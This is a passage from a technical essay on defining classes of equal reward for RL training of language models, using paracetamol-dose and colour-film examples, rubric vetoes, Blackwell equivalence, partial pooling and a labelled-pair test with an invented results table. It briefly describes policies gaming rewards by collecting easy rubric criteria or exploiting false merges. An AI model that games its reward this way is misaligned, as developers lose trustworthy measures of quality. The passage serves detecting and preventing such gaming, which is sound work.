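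The definition is more useful when the scores come from a better source than the reward model, such as expert raters or a stronger judge that is too slow for training. Developers could then check whether the reward model gives equal rewards to responses that those scores place in the same class.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) builds classes from the reward model's scores and an estimate of their noise. The method scores each response several times with random parts of the model switched off, and estimates the noise from how much the scores vary. It merges responses if their underlying rewards are probably within a chosen distance of each other. Suppose the two colour-film answers, which scored 0.25 apart, each have a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that their underlying rewards differ by less than 0.5 is about 81%, so the method would merge them if it required a probability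 of at least 80%. The method added 15% to the running time of GRPO.

Switching off parts of a reward model shows where its scores are unstable, but not where they are consistently wrong. If the model always scored one phrasing higher than an equally good one, its scores would vary little, and the method would put the two phrasings in different classes. The method also replaces rewards with ranks. If the concise, rambling and dangerously wrong paracetamol answers fall into three classes, they get 3, 2 and 1, so the step from rambling to dangerously wrong is no larger than the step from concise to rambling.

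### The same rubric profile

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, and a response's profile is its list of results on those criteria. Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question has two safety criteria (the right limit and a liver warning) and three ordinary ones (tablet count, brevity and plain language). One response gives the limit as 8,000 mg but meets the other four criteria. Another gives the correct limit of 4,000 mg and omits only the liver warning. Both score four out of five, so grouping responses by total score puts them in the same class, but grouping by profile separates them.

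Training on totals can also encourage this kind of substitution. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy can collect easy criteria in place of the one that matters. Several recent methods block this with a veto. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the total by the pass-or-fail results on certain criteria,

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_{k \in \text{veto}} s_k(y),$$

where $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. A single failure makes the reward zero. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, does the same for safety-critical criteria, and models there often met ten of eleven criteria and still scored zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives zero to a response that only partly meets two essential criteria.

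A veto stops extra points from offsetting a dangerous error, but it puts all responses that fail a safety criterion into one large class with zero reward. The answer with the wrong dose and the answer without a warning would both be in that class, so training would not favor the less dangerous one. Instead, two responses should share a class only if they have the same result on every safety criterion and the same total score on the other criteria. The developer would then have to set rewards that reflect how serious each failure is.

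Requiring the whole profile to match is usually too strict. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of ten criteria, and its errors are independent, two responses with identical true profiles get the same recorded profile only about 37% of the time. If only two safety criteria have to match, the figure is 82%. The block can also fail, because when two responses differ on one safety criterion, the same judge records no difference on it about 9.5% of the time.

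Better judging can't fix a poor rubric. In *Beyond Rubrics*, a model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it followed rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Missing criteria accounted for 34% of the failures the researchers examined, and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24%. If classes were based on profiles, a missing criterion would cause false merges and a needlessly rigid one would cause false splits. Writing the rubric after seeing a sample of responses might reduce both kinds of error.

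### The same value to the reader

A response to a practical question is useful because it helps someone decide what to do. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by how well they support decisions. Source A dominates source B if someone could reproduce B's signals by adding noise to A's, without knowing the truth. By Blackwell's theorem, explained in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), A dominates B exactly when every rational decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever they already believe and whatever is at stake. Two sources are equivalent if each dominates the other.

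Dixon (2026), in *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus*, applies the idea to texts. Two records $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent if, for every possible state of the world $\theta$,

$$p(y' \mid \theta) = a\,p(y \mid \theta),$$

with the same positive constant $a$ throughout. The constant cancels when a reader updates their beliefs, so both records lead to the same conclusions from any starting point. "4,000 mg in 24 hours" and "4,000,000 micrograms in 1,440 minutes" meet this condition. The bare and full answers don't, because the full one also reports the danger to the liver.

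Blackwell equivalence assumes an ideal reader who converts units without error and loses nothing by reading three paragraphs about brand names. Such a reader is never worse off with the rambling answer than with the bare one, since they can ignore the extra text. Real readers make mistakes and run out of patience, so the standard is too lenient about presentation. It is also too strict about content, because it separates two responses whenever only one of them contains a fact that could matter to some decision.

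A developer can instead specify the decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) notes that a source's value then depends on how much of the relevant information it preserves. When neither source dominates, the ranking can depend on the decision. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points this out for medical classification, where the value of information depends on how sure a doctor must be before intervening.

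In the paracetamol example, suppose again that the flat answer conveys 95% confidence and the hedged one 60%, and that readers rely on an answer without checking the packet if its confidence exceeds their personal threshold. A reader with a threshold of 50% relies on either answer, and one with a threshold of 97% checks the packet either way. The two answers lead to different actions only for readers whose thresholds lie between 60% and 95%.

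Requiring the same action would still separate "red" from "green", because someone filling in a quiz would write a different word. The better condition is that both responses let the reader do equally well:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of what the reader does} \mid y] = \mathbb{E}[\text{value of what the reader does} \mid y'].$$

The two colour answers belong in the same class because either earns the quiz mark. Under the condition, the full and bare paracetamol answers belong in different classes if some readers would do worse with the bare one. Likewise, the milligram and microgram versions belong in different classes if some readers would do worse with the microgram version.

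This definition comes closest of the three to what a reward for helpfulness should measure, but it is the hardest to apply. The developer has to say who the readers are, what they might do and how bad each mistake would be. That may be feasible for medical doses or customer service, but it is much harder for bedtime stories. A rubric can be a rough substitute if its criteria record the differences that would change what readers do.

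### Moving rewards part of the way

All these methods force a choice between merging two responses and separating them. Partial pooling avoids the choice by moving each reward towards the average of its class. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$ and its class has an average reward of $\bar r_c$, the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r_i = w\,\bar r_c + (1-w)\,r_i, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\omega^2},$$

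where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise in the scores and $\omega^2$ is the variance of true quality within the class. In a large class, where the average is known accurately, the expected squared error is $w^2\omega^2 + (1-w)^2\tau^2$, and this choice of $w$ makes it as small as possible.

If the noise variance is 0.04 and the true variance is 0.01, the weight is $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$. The table applies this weight to the two colour-film scores. The fourth column shows how much, with a KL coefficient of 0.04, the remaining gap would change the ideal odds between the answers.

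| Treatment | Adjusted rewards | Gap | Factor applied to the odds | Expected squared error, large class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 7.469 and 7.719 | 0.25 | 518 | 0.040 |
| Partial pooling | 7.569 and 7.619 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.008 |
| Full merging | 7.594 and 7.594 | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |

Full merging is exactly right only when the true variance within the class is zero, which makes $w$ equal 1. Here it does nearly as well as partial pooling, and both are far better than no pooling. But full merging does worse than no pooling when responses in a class differ greatly in quality. If the true variance were 0.16, $w$ would be 0.2, and full merging would have an error of 0.16, four times that of no pooling.

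Partial pooling also limits the damage from a false merge. Suppose a class contains five correct doses with a reward of 1 and one dangerous dose with a reward of 0. Full merging gives all six a reward of 0.83. With a weight of 0.8 on the class average, the correct doses get 0.87 and the dangerous one 0.67, so training still favours the correct ones. But 0.67 is far too high for a dangerous answer, so safe and dangerous answers shouldn't be pooled at all.

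GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can undo partial pooling. If every response in the group belongs to one class, pooling shrinks all the differences between their rewards by the same factor. The standard deviation shrinks by that factor too, so the advantages don't change. Partial pooling therefore needs a version of GRPO that leaves out the division.

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) provides the closest experimental evidence. Uniform smoothing, which moves every reward towards the group average, helped little in small amounts and hurt in larger ones. Sharing rewards only among responses with similar hidden states in the reward model worked better than ordinary GRPO and every amount of uniform smoothing. This supports pooling rewards among similar responses, although the method used neither meaning clusters nor the weight above. It is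 puzzling that uniform smoothing hurt, because dividing by the standard deviation should have cancelled its effect. Either the training used a different normalization or some of the differences between runs were due to chance.

To estimate the noise in a reward model's scores, a developer could score several paraphrases that raters judge equally good. The variance among those scores would also capture any arbitrary preference for one wording. Scoring the same text twice reveals no noise if the model always returns the same number. If scores have a variance of 0.05 within the class and 0.04 among such paraphrases, the true variance within the class is about 0.01.

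### A test with labelled pairs

A developer could test whether meaning clusters can serve as classes of equal reward by having two groups of people label pairs of the policy's own responses. One group decides whether the responses have the same meaning, and the other decides whether they are equally good, within a margin fixed in advance. A specialist also marks any pair in which one response is less safe. The groups shouldn't see each other's labels, because someone who knows that two responses were labelled as having the same meaning may be inclined to call them equally good.

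The table shows invented results for 200 pairs, as an illustration:

| | Equally good | Not equally good |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | 70 | 20, of which 4 differ in safety |
| **Different meaning** | 50 | 60 |

In this example, 78% of the pairs with the same meaning are equally good, compared with 45% of the pairs with different meanings, so meaning is informative about quality. But a rule that merged two responses if and only if they had the same meaning would make 20 false merges and leave 50 false splits.

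Whether the rule is worth using depends on how each error is weighted. Suppose a false split or an ordinary false merge carries a penalty of 1, and a false merge across a safety boundary carries a penalty of 99. A developer could also add a safety check that blocks some merges. Suppose this check wrongly separates six of the 70 equally good pairs.

| Rule | False splits | Ordinary false merges | Safety false merges | Total cost |
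|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge nothing | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Merge pairs with the same meaning | 50 | 16 | 4 | 462 |
| Same, with a check that misses one unsafe pair | 56 | 16 | 1 | 171 |
| Same, with a check that misses none | 56 | 16 | 0 | 72 |

Merging responses by meaning gives almost four times the total error penalty of merging nothing, entirely because of four wrongly merged pairs. Even one such pair would make merging the worse choice. Merging does even worse by comparison if false splits carry a smaller penalty, as they do when the separated responses get the same reward anyway.

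Four unsafe pairs are too few for a precise estimate. With weights like these, the chance of a safety difference has to be below about 1%, and a developer would need roughly 300 merged pairs with no unsafe ones to establish that with 95% confidence. Because unsafe pairs are rare, it makes sense to add extra ones deliberately and then weight the results by how often such pairs occur naturally. Xin's method can supply some of them without needing a labeller to compare meanings. Changing "4,000 mg" to "4 g" keeps the meaning the same, while changing it to "40,000 mg" creates a safety difference.

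A developer can test the proposal itself with human labels of meaning, then test a particular tool by replacing those labels with the tool's output. The tool could be an NLI model, an LLM judge or an encoder that reads each answer with its question. A more accurate tool might help if false merges are common only in the tool's clusters, but it won't help if they are already common with the human labels.

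The developer can also check each class by comparing the variance of its rewards with the variance among equally good paraphrases. A ratio well above 1 means that the class contains real differences in quality or that the reward model responds to something irrelevant, and the developer can use the human quality labels to tell which. A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence, because a reward model that ignored liver warnings would give similar scores to answers with and without them, making the class look uniform. Reliably telling a variance of 0.05 from one of 0.04 takes about 500 independent measurements of each.

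These checks should be repeated during training, because the policy's responses change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. For reward classes, this would mean running the same training with and without merging and having people compare the final responses. If the merged rewards kept rising while the human ratings fell, the policy would be exploiting a false merge that did not show up in the labelled pairs.
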